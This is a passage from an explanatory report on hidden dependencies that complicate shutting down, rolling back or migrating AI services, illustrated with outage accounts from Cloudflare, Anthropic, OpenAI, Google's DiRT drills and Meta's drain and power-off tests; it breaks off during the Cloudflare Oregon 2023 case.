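# Hidden dependencies in the shutdown, rollback and migration of AI services

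## What an AI service depends on, and what makes a shutdown safe

An AI service such as ChatGPT or Claude consists of a trained model and a serving system, which is the machines, software and people that take a user's request, run the model on it and return the answer. Most of the serving system is similar to what runs a bank's website, including databases, login pages, network equipment, power supplies and engineers on call. Operators constantly stop parts of it to repair a machine, withdraw a faulty release or move to another building. Now and then a stop takes down something that nobody had connected with it, or the service does not come back. Many of these failures stem from a hidden dependency, which is something a service needs to run, stop or restart that its operators have not recorded or have wrongly assumed to be replaceable.

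### The path of one request

A question typed into a chat window typically passes through seven systems, in an order that differs somewhat between companies.

| System | Power | Staff | Data | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network edge | Many small sites, often another company's | That company's engineers | Security rules, stored copies of pages | Ordinary servers |
| Login check | The site with the account database | Database and security engineers | Accounts, keys, open sessions | Ordinary servers |
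| Routing | Every site that serves the model | Engineers who manage the clusters | A list of healthy machines and the model on each | Ordinary servers |
| Safety classifier | Usually the model's own site | Staff who set its thresholds | The classifier's weights and settings | Often accelerators |
| Accelerator server | By far the largest load | Engineers who know the chip and its software | The model's weights, compiled code | One particular kind of chip |
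| Conversation database | The main copy's site and each replica's | Database engineers | Conversations and settings | Servers with fast storage |
| Logs and monitoring | Ideally a separate site | Engineers on call | Records, alarm rules | Ordinary servers |

The first machine to receive a user's question often belongs to another company, such as Cloudflare, whose servers stand between websites and their visitors. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) explains that these servers end the encrypted connection, pass the request through a proxy that applies each customer's security rules, and answer from a stored copy or fetch the page from the customer. One rule uses a score for how likely the visitor is to be a bot, and the scoring program reads a file of traits that a database query rebuilds every five minutes. On 18 November 2025, a change in database permissions caused the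 query to fill that file with duplicate rows. The proxy had reserved memory for 200 traits, against about 60 in normal use, and it crashed when the file exceeded that limit. SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025) lists ChatGPT and Sora, OpenAI's video generator, among the affected services.

Next, the service checks who is making the request. On 11 March 2026, routine maintenance made Anthropic's main application database very slow for almost three hours. Claude.ai slowed or failed, and new logins to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, failed. Requests through the API, which other companies' software uses to call the model, were unaffected, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude.ai (including login issues for Claude Code)* (2026). Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude.ai, API, Claude Code* (2026) describes another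 login fault a month later, when existing Claude Code sessions kept working but new logins failed. Users with open sessions can therefore be unaware that the login system has failed until their sessions expire.

Anthropic's first report of such a fault did not always show its full extent. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on claude.ai, console, and claude code* (2026), on an outage of 2 March, first reports that the API was working and that the problem was in the login paths. Seventy-six minutes later, it adds that some API methods were also failing. The incident report gives no cause, so the fault may have spread or the engineers may have missed a connection.

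After login, a request needs a machine to run the model. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) describes how Microsoft handles this step. A gateway takes the request, a load balancer picks healthy machines with room, and an inference engine runs the model. These belong to the data plane, the software and machines that answer users' requests. The control plane is the software that manages those machines and holds the settings for routing and for which model runs where. A data plane can often run for a while without its control plane, but engineers cannot change anything in the meantime. OpenAI's engineers had this problem in December 2024 during a lock-out, a fault that also disables the tools or access needed to repair it.

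A safety classifier checks both the user's prompt and the model's answer. Microsoft describes the content filter on its Azure cloud as a set of classification models that run on both. Someone has to decide whether the service should fail open (let requests through unchecked) or fail closed (refuse them) when the filter is unavailable. *The Calculus of Service Availability* (Treynor, Dahlin and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the two options with an exit door that lets people out during a power cut and a bank vault that stays shut when its badge reader cannot reach the database. A chat service that fails closed goes down with its classifier, while one that fails open keeps sending answers without users noticing that they are unchecked.

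Cloudflare's systems failed in three different ways during its outage. The newer version of its proxy returned errors. The older version let traffic through but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so customers who had set Cloudflare to block bots also blocked real people. Cloudflare's email filter kept delivering mail, but detected spam less accurately. Cloudflare later included a review of how each part of the proxy behaves when an error occurs in its list of repairs, which suggests that nobody had decided this beforehand.

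The model runs on accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of neural networks, such as NVIDIA's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that the company's models are too large for one chip and are split across tens of chips or more. Each chip holds a slice of the weights, the numbers learned in training, so losing one chip can stop the whole group.

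*Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* (Saereesitthipitak, Feigin and colleagues, 2026) describes how a group restarts. Each worker process prepares its chip, opens communication channels to the others and loads its slice of the weights. It then runs trial requests, during which the software selects the fastest routines for that chip and records them for replay. Finally, it measures the remaining memory and reserves it for the KV cache, the model's working record of the conversations in progress. The paper reports 5,762 restarts in 18 weeks on an NVIDIA cluster of 918 GPUs, about 46 a day, with a median duration of 3.5 minutes. In 4,443 of them, by a conservative count, the chips were undamaged and only the process and its preparation were lost. To cover such interruptions, operators pay year-round for headroom, spare capacity that can take on work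 when another part fails.

*LUMEN* (2026), a study of how serving systems recover, points out that a power fault disables every accelerator in a server at once. The fault also erases the KV cache. Software can rebuild the cache in seconds from the conversation text if that text is stored outside the server.

For a chat service, that place is a database. *Scaling PostgreSQL to power 800 million ChatGPT users* (Zhang, 2026) describes one that supports ChatGPT and OpenAI's API. A single machine, the primary, accepts every write. Nearly 50 replicas, copies that the primary keeps up to date, answer most reads from several regions. A region is a group of data centres in one area that the operator designs to fail independently of other areas. If the primary fails, the service can still read its records but cannot save new ones until a standby takes over. A cache in front of the database handles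 most of the read requests. When the cache fails, those requests all reach the database at once, slow answers time out, and programs retry, which adds to the load.

Staff need logs and monitoring to see what a service is doing, though neither helps answer users' questions. Both also take up capacity on the machines they monitor. During the Cloudflare outage, debugging tools that attach extra information to every error used so much processor time that they slowed the traffic still getting through. Cloudflare's public status page, which shared nothing with its network, went down the same day by coincidence, and this led some of the engineers to suspect an attack.

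### What has to go on working

A shutdown stops a model or service, with or without a replacement. Everything around it has to survive, including other products that use the same databases, the records, and the control plane, without which nobody can confirm or reverse the shutdown. A careful operator begins with a drain, which is a planned, gradual removal of traffic from a site or machine before it stops.

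A rollback returns a system to an earlier version of its software, settings or model. The earlier version must still exist and be able to read any data the newer one has written. The system that delivers new versions to the machines must also be working, because it delivers the old version too. Cloudflare ended its outage with a rollback. Engineers stopped distributing the automatically generated file, put a known good copy into the distribution queue by hand and forced the proxy to restart.

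Failover moves work from a failed component or site to a working one. It needs spare capacity at the destination, a current copy of the data and accurate information about which side is healthy. Brooker (2019) warns that different parts of a network often have conflicting information about what has failed, so a system can move its work towards the broken side. He adds that the system must be able to return to full redundancy, or failover will protect it only once. Ranganathan and colleagues found that about 74 percent of the serious incidents they studied at Microsoft produced a general server error. They take this as a sign that monitoring gaps let requests go to engines that could not serve them.

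Migration is a lasting move of a service to another site, provider, kind of chip or model. Both the old and new setups have to work during the move, and afterwards the new one has to work without the old. This is hard to check in advance because, while the old setup is running, it keeps supplying whatever the movers forgot. Migration is also harder at large scale. Zhang estimates that splitting ChatGPT's existing database across several machines would mean changing the applications in hundreds of places and could take months or years. OpenAI has moved the parts that divide easily and is still working on the rest.

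### How a dependency goes unrecorded

Some dependencies begin as a default that nobody chose. The software that translates Anthropic's programs for Google's TPUs permits extra numerical precision unless someone turns that setting off. Anthropic's engineers had used a workaround for months before they traced an error in Claude's choice of words to this setting, and the workaround had been hiding a second bug. Cloudflare's faulty query had a similar origin. It did not specify a database because the results had previously come from only one.

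Caches hide faults by returning answers stored before the fault began. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* reports that cached internal network addresses kept services running for about 20 minutes after the system that supplied the addresses began to fail, long enough for a bad change to spread.

People can be dependencies too. *brownouts reveal system boundaries*, a blog post by former Cloudflare employee jyn, quotes a rule that bank staff in sensitive positions must stay away from work for two consecutive weeks. The rule exists to expose fraud, which usually needs the fraudster's daily attention. If engineers at an AI company took the same leave, the company would learn which repairs only one of them knows how to make.

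New products create another kind of gap because engineers build them under different rules from older ones. OpenAI no longer allows new tables in the database that Zhang describes, so a feature that needs one stores its data in a different system. This protects the old database, but a recovery plan that covers only that database would miss those features. When a Cloudflare data centre in Oregon lost power in 2023, some of the company's newer products went down.

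Circular dependencies, where two components each need the other to start, are the hardest to notice in normal operation. Suppose a login service reads its settings from a store that admits only programs that have logged in. This can work for years while both are running, but after a full shutdown neither can start without the other. Cloudflare's customers had a milder version of this problem in 2025. To change their settings, they had to pass a login page that used Cloudflare's own bot test, which had failed along with the network.

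Suppliers have suppliers, too. jyn's employer learned that its time-tracking tool relied on Cloudflare on the day the tool stopped working.

Incident records only partly fill these gaps. Ranganathan and colleagues sorted 156 serious incidents from April to June 2025 and attributed about 60 percent to the inference engine and 20 percent to infrastructure. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), also on Microsoft's services, gives infrastructure as the primary cause. The studies cover different periods and may define their categories differently. Ranganathan and colleagues, for example, count exhausted resources as an engine failure. When an incident had several causes, they recorded only the one that came first in its summary. That is a sensible way to count, but an omitted cause may be the dependency nobody knew about. These limits are a reason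 to run a rehearsal, which is a deliberate, supervised failure, drain or move of a live or realistic system to see what breaks.

### The arithmetic of availability

Availability is the share of time in which a service works. If the service fails whenever any one of its parts fails, and the parts fail independently, its availability is the product of theirs, as AWS's *Availability*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, sets out. Take five components in series, each up 99.9 percent of the time:

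0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 ≈ 0.995

Each component alone is down for just under nine hours a year. The service is down for about 44.

Independent copies, by contrast, raise availability. If two copies are each up 99.9 percent of the time, both are down at once for 0.001 × 0.001 of the time, which gives 99.9999 percent availability, or about half a minute of outage a year. But if both rely on a login database that the plan omits, and that database is also up 99.9 percent of the time, the actual availability is 0.999 × 0.999999. That is slightly under 99.9 percent, or almost nine hours of outage a year. Adding more copies cannot raise availability above that of the shared database.

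Whether failures are independent matters much more in the second calculation than in the first. If the five components in series tend to fail together, their outages overlap and the service's availability is somewhat higher than 99.5 percent. A second copy, however, loses most of its benefit if it tends to fail at the same time as the first. Treynor and colleagues note that failures are always correlated to some degree in practice, and that the distance between sites is a poor guide to how much.

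They also calculate how little time a demanding availability target leaves people to respond to an outage. A service that aims to be available 99.99 percent of the time can be down for 53 minutes a year. Five critical dependencies, each available 99.999 percent of the time, together use up 26 of those minutes. If the service also has one full outage and three partial ones of its own, the full outage can last 17 minutes, which allows two to raise the alarm, five for an engineer to start work and ten to fix the problem.

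A long record without a major outage is only limited reassurance. jyn dates Cloudflare's previous global outage to July 2019, so about three hours down in more than six years is roughly 99.995 percent availability. (jyn's own figure, 99.99995, understates the downtime about a hundredfold.) Those three hours still exceed three years' allowed downtime for a service that aims at 99.99 percent. AWS's *Availability with dependencies* says that some dependencies have no known availability and that calculations that multiply availabilities give only a rough order of magnitude. Leaving out a hidden dependency always makes the result too high, because the missing factor is below one.

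### Four tests of a safe stop

Availability measures how well a service keeps running, so a service can score very well on it even if nobody has ever deliberately shut down the whole service. The four tests below are this report's own summary of what a deliberate shutdown has to achieve.

1. The right thing stops. Anthropic offers Claude through its own API, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI. When it corrected a routing fault in September 2025, the fix went out on the 4th and reached the last of these platforms on the 18th. A shutdown is a simpler change and might travel faster, but somebody still needs the full list of places where the model runs.

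2. Nothing else stops. Anthropic's database maintenance in March 2026 failed this test when it blocked sign-ins to Claude Code.

3. Safety checks, logs and data survive. If a fallback model (a second model that receives requests when the first is unavailable or blocked from answering) takes over, its traffic must still pass a working classifier, and users must keep their conversations.

4. The service can start again. At Cloudflare a backlog of login attempts overwhelmed the customers' control page ten minutes after the main repair, and it took until about 15:30, nearly an hour, to recover. An AI service faces more than that in a cold start, a return from fully stopped with no loaded models and empty caches. The median of 3.5 minutes on NVIDIA's cluster is for one group of chips while the others carry on. After a full stop every group loads its weights at the same time, and the database has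 no cache in front of it.

These tests can conflict. A classifier that fails closed prevents unchecked answers from going out, but it also stops the service for everyone, even if nothing else has failed. If it fails open, the service stays up but answers go out unchecked. An operator who does not choose in advance will get whichever behaviour the code happens to have, as Cloudflare did with its two proxies.

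## Google and Meta: how planned failures reveal dependencies

Google's engineers have broken their own systems on purpose since 2006. That year, the site reliability engineers who keep the company's services running founded Disaster Recovery Testing (DiRT), according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. Kripa Krishnan, who managed the programme, describes its early years in *Weathering the Unexpected* (2012). Once a year, over several days, staff must cope with failures caused by colleagues, some in live systems. The organisers bar certain experts and managers from helping, since they might be unreachable in a real disaster.

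### An earthquake at headquarters

In the first exercises, teams wrote safe tests of their own services, based on a hypothetical disaster. The organisers then caused their first large outage, in the servers that manage Google's source code. It revealed several critical functions that relied on those servers and had no second copy. After engineers fixed these, the organisers simulated an earthquake in the San Francisco Bay Area.

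The organisers shut down a data centre that housed some of Google's internal systems, and several services turned out to run only there. Some teams tried to get round the outage by moving their services to workstations in their offices. But the imaginary earthquake had struck close to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, so the organisers disconnected the offices too. Losing the data centre also disrupted the login systems in ways few people had foreseen, and most teams could no longer get into their workstations.

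The move to workstations failed because the organisers imagined an event and switched off what it would have affected. The move might well have passed a test that switched off only the data centre. Organisers who switch off components one at a time from an inventory leave running anything the inventory omits.

Other failures involved people and procedures. With Mountain View cut off, offices elsewhere had to take over emergency duty around the clock, but the outage had affected the system engineers needed to redirect alerts to them. An approvals system moved successfully to another site but was useless there, because everyone who could approve requests or change the list of approvers was in Mountain View. When the organisers tested the emergency communications plan, only one person found it and joined the right conference call. In the next drill, more than 100 people found it, and the organisers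 learned that the line could hold only 40 callers.

In another test, a data centre had to run on its generators for so long that it needed a large delivery of diesel, and the staff could not ask the usual approvers at headquarters. Google had a written procedure for emergency spending, which an audit of its documents before the test would have found, but the staff did not know where it was. Instead, they found an employee who offered to put a six-figure sum on his own credit card.

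The programme's organisers can only rehearse the failures they think of. Krishnan told Network Computing that Hurricane Sandy, which hit the US East Coast in 2012, "corrected a lot of our assumptions".

### Planned outages of Chubby

When a service almost never fails, engineers stop planning for its absence. One example is Google's lock service, Chubby, which programs running on many machines use to agree on matters such as which of them is in charge, and to store small amounts of important data. Chubby's designers cared more about availability and reliability than about speed (Burrows, 2006, *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems*).

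The worldwide version of Chubby failed so rarely that other teams built services that could not work without it. When it failed, those services failed too, often in ways users could see. *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter of Google's book on site reliability engineering, describes this as over-reliance, based on a belief that Chubby was more available than it was. Chubby's operators responded by deliberately taking it offline from time to time.

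Planned outages need not break an availability promise. If a service promises 99.99 percent availability and has not failed for eleven months, its operators can switch it off for half an hour and stay within its yearly allowance of 53 minutes. If another service stops too, its owners either did not know that it depended on the first or had assumed that the first would always be available. The operators can usually end a planned outage when they see the damage, which they could not do in a real failure. Regular outages also limit how many such dependencies can build up. They still disrupt users of the dependent services, which is easier to justify inside one company than when those services have outside customers.

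### Maelstrom and the order of a drain

Facebook (now Meta) changes its software every day, so an annual exercise is too infrequent, and the company added smaller tests that it runs several times a week. The software used for these tests, described in *Maelstrom* (Veeraraghavan, Meza and colleagues, 2018), moves traffic out of a failing data centre and later brings it back.

The main difficulty is draining services in the right order. If a web service fetches its data from a storage service in the same building, engineers have to move the web traffic elsewhere before they drain the storage service. Otherwise, requests still arrive at the building and the web service has to fetch data from a distant one, which slows every response.

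Maelstrom follows a runbook, a plan that software can execute. A runbook consists of tasks, such as moving a share of the traffic, restarting a group of programs or changing a setting, connected by arrows. An arrow from task A to task B means that B cannot start until A has finished. The arrows must not form a loop, since no task in a loop could start. A task can have a condition that must hold before it begins and another that must hold before it counts as complete.

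The runbook for Facebook's messaging service has two tasks. The first sends new sessions to other data centres. The second restarts the programs that hold the remaining sessions, which closes those sessions and makes users' apps reconnect elsewhere. Before the second task begins, Maelstrom checks that the number of open sessions has fallen below a threshold. It also spaces out the restarts, because opening a session takes a lot of computing and a rush of reconnections could overload the other sites. At its natural pace, the drain takes about an hour, compared with ten minutes for ordinary web traffic. An AI service faces a similar choice when one group of accelerators is partway through a long answer. It can let the answer finish, or cut it off and start again elsewhere.

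To find out which systems depend on which, Facebook's engineers give each team a questionnaire about various disasters and examine records of which programs call which. They then drain a little traffic and gradually increase the amount. Veeraraghavan and colleagues found that these drain tests were a more reliable check on dependencies than analyzing logs and traces, probably because logs mostly record normal operation, and a service may need some things only when it starts or when something else has failed.

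One drain test exposed a dependency missing from the runbook. The drain itself went well, and the engineers would have recorded a success if the test had ended once the site was empty. But 55 minutes into the test, they returned the web traffic while a service it relied on was still drained, and errors rose in proportion to the traffic. The errors continued for more than five hours, until an operator restored the other service at minute 375. The team then added the missing dependency and improved its error monitoring.

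After more than four years of such corrections, the runbook for draining all user-facing traffic from one data centre had 79 tasks and 109 dependencies. Only eight tasks were on the critical path, the chain that determines the total time. The times below come from a real disaster in which Facebook emptied a whole data centre. The last column is based on ratios that Veeraraghavan and colleagues calculated by adding up the time each service would take alone.

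| Phase | With Maelstrom | One service at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Drain web traffic | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Drain all user-facing traffic | 40 minutes | about 4.4 hours |
| Drain all traffic | 110 minutes | about 11.5 hours |
| Restore web traffic | 50 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Restore all traffic | 2 hours | about 11 hours |

Web traffic takes five times as long to restore as to drain, because a drain spreads one site's load over many others, while a restoration sends it all back to a single site whose caches are cold. Restoration can also disrupt other services. In one incident, a storage system that had missed updates during a network failure began catching up at more than ten times its normal rate. This filled the network, so other services could not move the data they needed.

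Facebook used the same runbooks in real failures. When cable cuts removed over 85 percent of one data centre's network capacity, operators moved most user-facing traffic out in about 17 minutes and all traffic in about an hour and a half. Another time, a settings change crashed every copy of a search component in one data centre. Engineers noticed after two minutes. Finding the cause took 20 minutes after that, but draining the traffic took only seven. Veeraraghavan and colleagues say draining cut the effect on users by about 60 percent, which is consistent with users being affected for nine minutes instead of 22. The saving was probably larger, because the 22 minutes don't include repairing the fault.

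### The outage of 4 October 2021

A drain assumes that most of the company's sites are healthy and that engineers can reach them. Veeraraghavan and colleagues state the first assumption explicitly, saying they expect a disaster to affect only a fraction of the infrastructure. Facebook's larger exercises, called storms, had taken services, data centres and entire regions offline, but had never simulated the loss of the backbone, the private network that connects all the data centres.

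Facebook's *More details about the October 4 outage* (2021) describes how a command issued during routine maintenance took down every connection in the company's backbone network. The command was meant to assess how much backbone capacity was available. An audit tool should have blocked it, but the tool had a bug.

A safety rule then made the outage worse. Facebook ran its DNS servers, which translate names such as facebook.com into network addresses, at the smaller sites that link it to the public internet. If one of these sites lost contact with the data centres, it stopped announcing its DNS servers to the rest of the internet. That is sensible when one site has a fault and others can take over, but on 4 October every site lost contact, so they all stopped announcing their servers. The DNS servers were still running, but nobody outside Facebook's network could reach them.

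Facebook's engineers had now lost both their normal connection to the data centres and the out-of-band network, a separate connection meant for emergencies. Many of the tools they would have used to investigate relied on DNS. Facebook sent engineers to the data centres, but its own security slowed them down because the buildings are hard to enter and the equipment is hard to modify even with physical access. Communications of the ACM cites news reports that engineers could not get in, while Facebook's account mentions only extra time to activate the secure access procedures. The outage lasted about six hours, according to Meta engineer Richard (2022) in *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously*.

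The drills helped with the restart. Power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return of traffic could have damaged anything from electrical systems to caches. Facebook credits its storm drills with teaching engineers how to raise the load gradually, and says services returned without another widespread failure.

Engineers could rehearse parts of the outage at a single site, since no company is likely to cut its whole backbone as an experiment. They could block DNS for one team and see which repair tools stop working, or treat both remote access routes as unavailable and time how long an engineer takes to enter the building and change a router's settings. Either test would reveal a dependency that lengthened the outage, even if nobody had foreseen the command that caused it.

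### A blocked rollback and a region without power

A complete loss of power raises the problem of circular dependencies. Meta starts and stops its programs with control-plane software called Twine, but Twine is itself made up of programs that something has to start. Meta (2022) argued that theory and design documents alone could not show what such low-level systems need to recover, and introduced BellJar, a set of tools for testing this.

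One of these dependencies later blocked a rollback. *(Almost) Fail & Tell*, by Lopreiato, Iyengar and colleagues, describes a faulty release of Twine's scheduler, which decides which programs run on which machines. The release began stopping programs that should have kept running, including a small database that the scheduler needed to work. A separate, higher-level scheduler should have managed that database, but the arrangement had changed at some point without anyone noticing. Twine's scheduler stopped, and engineers could not roll back the release in the normal way because that process used the scheduler.

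Meta had released the change to only one data centre, so engineers drained that site and most users saw only a short outage. They then used the BellJar tools to start a temporary copy of the scheduler by hand, with the faulty code switched off. Once it was running, they could do an ordinary rollback. Meta already had automated checks on these tools, but Lopreiato and colleagues noted that engineers seldom used the tools themselves. Their team now holds regular, mandatory drills.

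Meta's *Lights Out, Systems On* (2026) describes how the company worked up to cutting power to whole regions. Engineers first tested new regions that were not yet in production and "shadow" regions that replicate real ones. They then moved to the newest and smallest production regions, and finally to large ones with storage, AI and data-warehouse workloads. In the full exercise, they cut the power without any preparation and waited about as long as responders take in a real incident before stopping the company's global schedulers from sending work to the region.

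The work uncovered a fault in the shutdown procedure itself. Meta sends programs a signal to warn of a power failure, and Twine uses these signals to stop them in an orderly way. The signal also reached Twine's own control programs, which shut down before they had finished stopping everything else. Meta changed them to ignore it. The fault matters for any plan to switch off an AI service by a broadcast command, because the software that carries out the command must keep running until everything else has stopped.

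Meta says it has laid circular dependencies "to rest" with automated tests before each release and a kit for starting Twine by hand. The kit seems the better reason for confidence because the tests may miss some dependencies. Meta says they catch "most, if not all" of them, and the incident that Lopreiato and colleagues describe shows how much damage a single one can do.

### What each kind of rehearsal can find

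The exercises at Google and Meta vary in how much they actually switch off, and this determines what they can find.

| Rehearsal | What happens | Dependencies it can find | Dependencies it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table-top exercise | Staff talk through a failure, and nothing stops | Missing instructions, absent approvers, unclear authority | Those unknown to everyone taking part |
| Fault injection | Engineers break one component or connection in a running system | Programs that cannot cope without that component | Those that matter only when many parts fail together |
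| Single-site drain | Traffic leaves a site, but its machines stay on | Wrong order of steps, too little headroom elsewhere | Remaining links to the drained site, needs at cold start |
| Full-site disconnection | Engineers cut a site's network links or its power | Services that exist only there; after a power cut, circular dependencies at start-up | Those that all sites share |

A table-top exercise is easy to run and can cover disasters too dangerous to cause deliberately. But participants describe the system as they believe it works, which may not be how it works. Such an exercise could have missed that Google's approvals system depended on where the approvers were located if participants had discussed only the software.

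After user traffic has been moved away from a site, other sites can still depend on it without anyone noticing. Its databases may still send them updates, and a program elsewhere may still read a file from one of its machines. Facebook's storm tests expose these dependencies by stopping all traffic between services, halting the copying of data and blocking the site's network connections. Cloudflare had run only partial tests in Oregon when a power failure there in 2023 caused a more extensive shutdown than any it had tried.

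Blocking a site's network also differs from cutting its power because the programs keep running, with their settings loaded and their caches at least partly full, so engineers can reconnect the site without a cold start. Even a power cut leaves every other site running, and one of those may host a shared login system or DNS service that stays up throughout the test. Testing dependence on a shared service requires taking down the service itself, as Google did with Chubby. A drill for withdrawing an AI model everywhere would need to combine several of these methods.

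### Do rehearsals cause the outages they are meant to prevent?

Krishnan says that Google's DiRT tests have caused accidental outages and, in some cases, lost revenue. Facebook's first drain tests covered only web servers, yet they took more than ten hours and triggered failures that affected service.

Both companies therefore limit the damage in advance. At Google, a group of engineers from different teams reviews each test, and every test needs a plan for reversing it. A command centre monitors all the tests in progress and can stop any of them. If a team knows that its service would not survive, it can declare the service failed and keep it out of the test. This spares users a pointless outage, but if the login service is exempt, for example, nobody learns what else would have failed with it.

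Maelstrom moves traffic in steps and checks the health of every data centre between steps. It halts if a condition is not met, which happens about once in every several dozen tests. It also alerts an operator if a task runs longer than three quarters of its earlier runs did. Before its power-off tests, Meta decided that it would accept brief errors but not lost data, permanent damage to a building or lasting effects beyond the region.

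These safeguards can also fail. Meta's audit tool, a stop rule of the same kind, failed to block the command that caused the October 2021 outage. An operator who relies on an automatic halt should test it with a harmless command that it ought to block.

The evidence for rehearsals comes from the companies that run them. Veeraraghavan and colleagues say that before regular tests, outdated tools often delayed the response to a disaster, and that Maelstrom has helped in more than 100 data-centre failures and service incidents. Neither they nor Krishnan counts the outages that tests caused or compares them with the outages that tests prevented, and there is no comparison with a similar company that has no testing programme. The better argument for rehearsals is that they expose a faulty dependency while the people who can repair it are already on call. A dependency that breaks a test would probably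 have broken the service eventually. This argument holds only where operators can reverse the test quickly, which is why both programmes began with small tests.

### When there is no spare site

A drain test also requires spare capacity at other sites. Suppose an AI company runs a model at three equal sites. If each is 60 percent busy, any two can carry the whole load, but if each is 90 percent busy, the company has to turn away about a quarter of its requests during the test. Veeraraghavan and colleagues warn that capacity shortages take time to fix, because someone has to buy, deliver and install the machines, and that moving traffic to sites without enough headroom can bring those sites down too. A company short of accelerators may therefore be unable to test what happens when a site fails.

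The operator of an AI service could drain a site at night, when fewer people are using the service, but that would not show whether the remaining sites can carry the daytime peak. It could also reduce the computing power each request needs. Some of Facebook's systems simplify how they rank content when they are short of computing power, and an AI service could shorten its answers or send some requests to a smaller model. The service then also depends on the smaller model, and engineers have to check that it works with the safety classifier. Pausing training runs may free some chips, if they can run the model and have the right software installed.

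A better time to test a full restart is before a new cluster has any customers. Meta began its power-off tests at that stage, when a failure could do little harm. An AI company could cut the power to a new cluster, start it again from nothing and measure how long the weights take to load on every machine at once. A cluster with users would probably take longer to restart, because it would also have to handle a backlog of logins and a flood of database requests.

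Meta's results so far provide little evidence of how a model-serving system behaves when a region loses power. The large regions it switched off contained AI workloads, but Meta says its tests have mostly checked storage and databases, and that it is still extending them to regions with live client traffic.

Engineers can test much of a chat service without accelerators, so the tests don't take any away from customers. Login, routing and the conversation database run on ordinary servers, and engineers can replace the model with a simple program that returns fixed text. They can then make the login database fail or restore old conversations from a backup.

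## Cloudflare in Oregon, 2023 and 2024: a power failure that earlier tests had not covered

On 2 November 2023, a data centre near Portland, Oregon, lost power, and for about six hours Cloudflare's customers could not reliably change their settings. The control plane, which handles those changes, depended on the data centre in ways that Cloudflare had missed. Customers' websites stayed up because Cloudflare's data plane runs in hundreds of cities and could operate without that data centre. An AI company in the same position could keep answering users while being unable to withdraw a model or tighten a safety filter.

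Cloudflare had rehearsed the loss of its Oregon data centres before the 2023 power failure, but those tests had not revealed the problem. The same building lost power again less than five months later, after a large repair programme, so the two outages can be compared.

### Three buildings that should have covered for each other

Cloudflare ran its control plane mainly in three data centres around Hillsboro, each with several utility feeds and network connections. Prince (2023) explains in *Post mortem on the Cloudflare Control Plane and Analytics Outage* that the company wanted them far enough apart that one natural disaster was unlikely to hit all three, but close enough to copy data between them continuously. If one failed, the other two were meant to carry on. Asked later about natural disasters, Prince said the sites have to be close together because all of them accept changes to the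 data, and that in the worst case Cloudflare would move everything to Europe or Asia (The Stack, *40-hour Cloudflare outage*).

Cloudflare had started building this high-availability cluster four years earlier and had not finished it. Some services, especially those for newer products, still ran outside it. By default, these ran in PDX-04, the largest of the three buildings, where Cloudflare rented space from Flexential. PDX-04 also housed more than a third of the cluster's machines and Cloudflare's largest analytics system.

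Cloudflare had deliberately left its logging systems out of the cluster. If PDX-04 failed, logs would stay at the edge of the network until the data center came back, and the company considered that delay acceptable.

### How the building lost power

At 08:50 UTC (1:50 a.m. in Oregon), the local utility, Portland General Electric, shut down one of the building's power feeds for unplanned maintenance. Flexential started its generators and ran them alongside the remaining feed. Prince calls this unusual, since either source could have powered the building alone. Flexential did not tell Cloudflare, whose monitoring could not detect a change in the source of power. Prince says Cloudflare would have moved control-plane services out of the building if it had been warned. It would have had nearly three hours to do so.

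At about 11:40 a high-voltage transformer on the site had a ground fault, in which current escapes from a circuit into the earth. The equipment that limits damage from such faults also shut down all ten generators. Batteries should then have powered the building for about ten minutes, but Cloudflare's two routers there went offline at 11:44. By 12:01 every customer in the building had lost power.

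Somebody now had to restart the generators by hand. According to Flexential employees who spoke to Cloudflare unofficially, the building's access control system had no battery supply, so it was down too. The night shift was security staff and one technician, who had been in the job for a week. The generators did not run again until 12:48. PDX-04's design had a Tier III certificate, an industry rating for redundant power and cooling, but Flexential had obtained it before construction, and a design certificate does not cover overnight staffing.

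Other operators also need someone who can reach the building. After a cooling failure in the Netherlands in July 2026, Google Cloud (2026) recorded that cooling had fully recovered by 21:24. A technician arrived at 22:40 to recover the console servers, which engineers use to reach other equipment remotely, and the affected customers' network was not fully restored until 00:33.

### What Cloudflare knew and what it inferred

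Prince published his account within days, before Flexential had explained what happened. He notes where it becomes partly "informed speculation". Some of the main claims have much stronger evidence than others.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Cloudflare's routers went offline at 11:44 | Cloudflare's own monitoring |
| Flexential first reported a problem at 12:28 | The message itself |
| The batteries began to fail after four minutes | The time Cloudflare's equipment failed, set against an approximate time for the ground fault |
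| The fault was on the transformer for the second feed | Cloudflare's belief, unconfirmed by Flexential or the utility |
| The utility's maintenance caused the fault | Cloudflare's inference; Prince allows that it may have been a coincidence |
| A new technician was alone and the access system was down | Unofficial remarks by Flexential employees |
| Flexential kept the utility feed on because of a scheme to supply power to the grid | A possibility Cloudflare raised; Flexential had not answered its question |

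The staffing claim has had the most attention but rests on some of the weakest evidence. Data Center Frontier's *Cloudflare Outage* treats the lack of trained staff as the most telling of the site's problems, although it notes that Flexential had confirmed none of this. Its main conclusion does not depend on the disputed details. Cloudflare's services would have failed whatever stopped the building, because of how Cloudflare had arranged its own software, but Flexential's repairs clearly affected how long they stayed down.

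### Why the earlier tests had passed

Two data systems that processed Cloudflare's logs and supplied its analytics ran only in PDX-04. Kafka queues streams of records for other programs to read, and ClickHouse is a database for analyzing very large numbers of records. Services in the high-availability cluster relied on these systems, so some services with working copies in all three buildings could not function without PDX-04.

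Cloudflare had tested the cluster by taking each of the other two data centres offline, and then both at once. In another test, it switched off the cluster's machines in PDX-04 and left the rest of the building running.

| Test or event | Other two sites | Cluster machines in PDX-04 | Kafka and ClickHouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other sites taken offline | One or both off | On | On |
| Cluster's part of PDX-04 taken offline | On | Off | On |
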